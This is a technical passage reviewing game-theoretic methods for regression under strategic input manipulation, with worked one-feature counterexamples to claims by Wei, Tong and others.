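Wei and colleagues report that their splitting method was twice as fast as the 2022 sphere solver on the sparse problem in the table. But the sphere solver took 1.35 seconds in their test and 0.037 seconds in the original one, for a problem of the same size and type. Something probably slowed it down in the newer test, since the cone program ran about three times faster on their computer than on the older one. The splitting method took about 18 times as long as the sphere solver did in the original test. Even in Wei and colleagues' own tests, the sphere solver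 was faster on some problems, such as sparse ones with three times as many examples as features.

### Does it always find the global minimum?

Wei and colleagues also claim that their method always ends at a global minimum. To test this, let $r$ stand for $(\tilde{w}, \tilde{a})$ and write the learner's error as $r^{\top}Hr + 2g^{\top}r$ plus a constant. A minimum on the sphere has to satisfy the first-order conditions

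$$(H + \mu I)\,r = -g, \qquad |r| = 1$$

for some number $\mu$. These conditions also hold at maxima and at local minima that are not global. As the 2022 paper states, a global minimum must meet one more condition, which is that $H + \mu I$ has no negative eigenvalues. Wei and colleagues prove that their method approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions, and conclude that these points are global minima without checking the eigenvalues.

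Two examples with one feature are enough to show that this conclusion is wrong. Let both inputs be 1, with true values 1.25 and −0.75, targets 2 and −2, and $\lambda = 1$. Two weights are local minima:

| Weight | Attacked predictions | Learner's error | μ | Eigenvalues of H + μI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.25, 1.75 |
| −1 | 0.5, −1.5 | 1.125 | −0.75 | −0.25, 1.25 |

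Starting from $w = -2$ with a penalty of 10, the splitting method settles at $w = -1$, where the error is nine times the minimum. A larger penalty does not help, because $w = -1$ remains a stable end point.

The mistake is in the proof of *strong duality*, the property that a related maximisation problem has the same optimal value as the original. The proof assumes that a combined function (the Lagrangian) has a minimum wherever its gradient is zero, but the function has no minimum when $\mu$ is negative. In this example the related problem has an optimal value of 0, but the lowest error is 0.125.

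The method may still work well in practice. On the real data, its error was within 0.01% of the cone program's, so it found the global minimum there. A learner can check the result by computing $\mu = -r^{\top}(Hr+g)$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $H + \mu I$. If that eigenvalue is clearly negative, the method has stopped at the wrong point and needs to be restarted from a different one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two solvers in the 2022 paper, a Newton-type method, may also miss the global minimum, so the same check is useful there.

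### What the learner has to know

The main objection to the game is that the learner must know every provider's target and how much each provider loses by making changes. One reviewer of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, in a review published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020), called the model natural but said its potential applications seemed narrow.

The one-feature example shows what happens when the learner is wrong. The weight 0.618 is right for a target of 2 and $\lambda = 1$. The table gives the prediction for other providers, whose true value is still 1:

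| Provider | w = 1 | w = 0.618 |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Honest | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Changes cost four times as much | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| Changes cost a quarter as much | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Target is 3 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Target is 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Training for an attack helps if the real attack is in the expected direction and at least as strong as expected. Otherwise, the weight from ordinary training can be better. Overestimating the attacker during training can therefore make the predictions worse, whereas in a measurement it only loosens the bound.

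The fast solvers also work only if $\lambda$ is the same for all providers. If some providers can change their inputs more easily than others, $a$ differs between providers and the change of variables no longer puts all the predictions on one sphere.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, offer a more flexible method that simulates the attacker's search step by step and computes how the result changes with the learner's weights. It can therefore handle different costs for different providers and losses other than squared error. In their test, a wine producer altered the measurements of a rival's white wines to push their predicted quality toward 0. As the attacker put more weight on reaching this target, the error of ridge regression rose, while the error of the learner that expected the attack stayed almost constant. But this learner knew the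 attacker's costs exactly, and Naveiro and Ríos Insua leave unknown costs to future work. Twenty random starts all converged, but this does not prove that the method found the global minimum.

### Giving the attacker's aims probabilities

In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) use probabilities to model a learner's uncertainty about the attacker's goals, and give conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because, with several equilibria, the learner would not know which one to prepare for.

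The same idea works in the one-feature example. Suppose the provider's target is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The learner then minimises the average of the two squared errors:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{w+2w^2}{1+w^2} - 1\right)^2 + \frac12\left(\frac{w}{1+w^2} - 1\right)^2.$$

The best weight is about 0.675, which gives an expected squared error of 0.148, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary weight of 1. So the learner gains from expecting an attack even without knowing its direction, mainly because a lower weight makes the predictor less sensitive. But a learner with no basis for the probabilities may prefer to plan for the worst target, as in the choice of which inputs to inspect.

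Bayesian versions have seen limited use because their equilibria are hard to compute.

### Many learners and one attacker

Tong and colleagues study $n$ learners who choose their weights at the same time, knowing that one attacker will then send the same false inputs to all of them. Each learner's best weights depend on the others', because the attack does. The exact error is too complicated to work with, so they replace it with a simpler expression that they derive as an upper bound. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all learners use the same weights, and each learner can find them by minimising

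$$|Xw - y|^2 + \frac{q\,(n+1)}{2\lambda^2}\,|t-y|^2\,|w|^4.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error on honest data, with one row of $X$ for each example. The second term penalizes large weights, and the penalty grows with the share $q$ of attacked inputs, the number of learners and the distance between targets and true values. The problem is convex, so any standard solver can solve it.

In the one-feature example with a single learner and $q = 1$, the formula gives $w = 0.59$, close to the exact value of 0.618, and an attacked prediction of 0.95. The weight falls to 0.54 with two learners and to 0.38 with ten. Tong and colleagues report that weights chosen this way were much more robust in their experiments than those from ordinary regularised regression.

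They assume that the learners know $q$ and $\lambda$, which they call a strong assumption and relax in the experiments. The formula needs less information about the targets than the exact game does, because it uses only their overall distance from the true values and not their direction.

However, the simplified error is not always an upper bound on the error under attack, because the derivation drops a term that can be positive. In the one-feature example with a target of 0 and $w = 0.5$, the squared error under attack is 0.36, but the simplified error is only 0.31. The full bound in the paper includes an unspecified constant that could cover the difference, but the simplified game leaves it out. With that target, the best weight is 1, which gives a prediction of 0.5 under attack. The formula still recommends 0.59, which lowers the prediction to 0.44. The simplification is therefore most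 useful when providers want predictions further from zero than the truth, and it can increase the error when they want predictions closer to zero.
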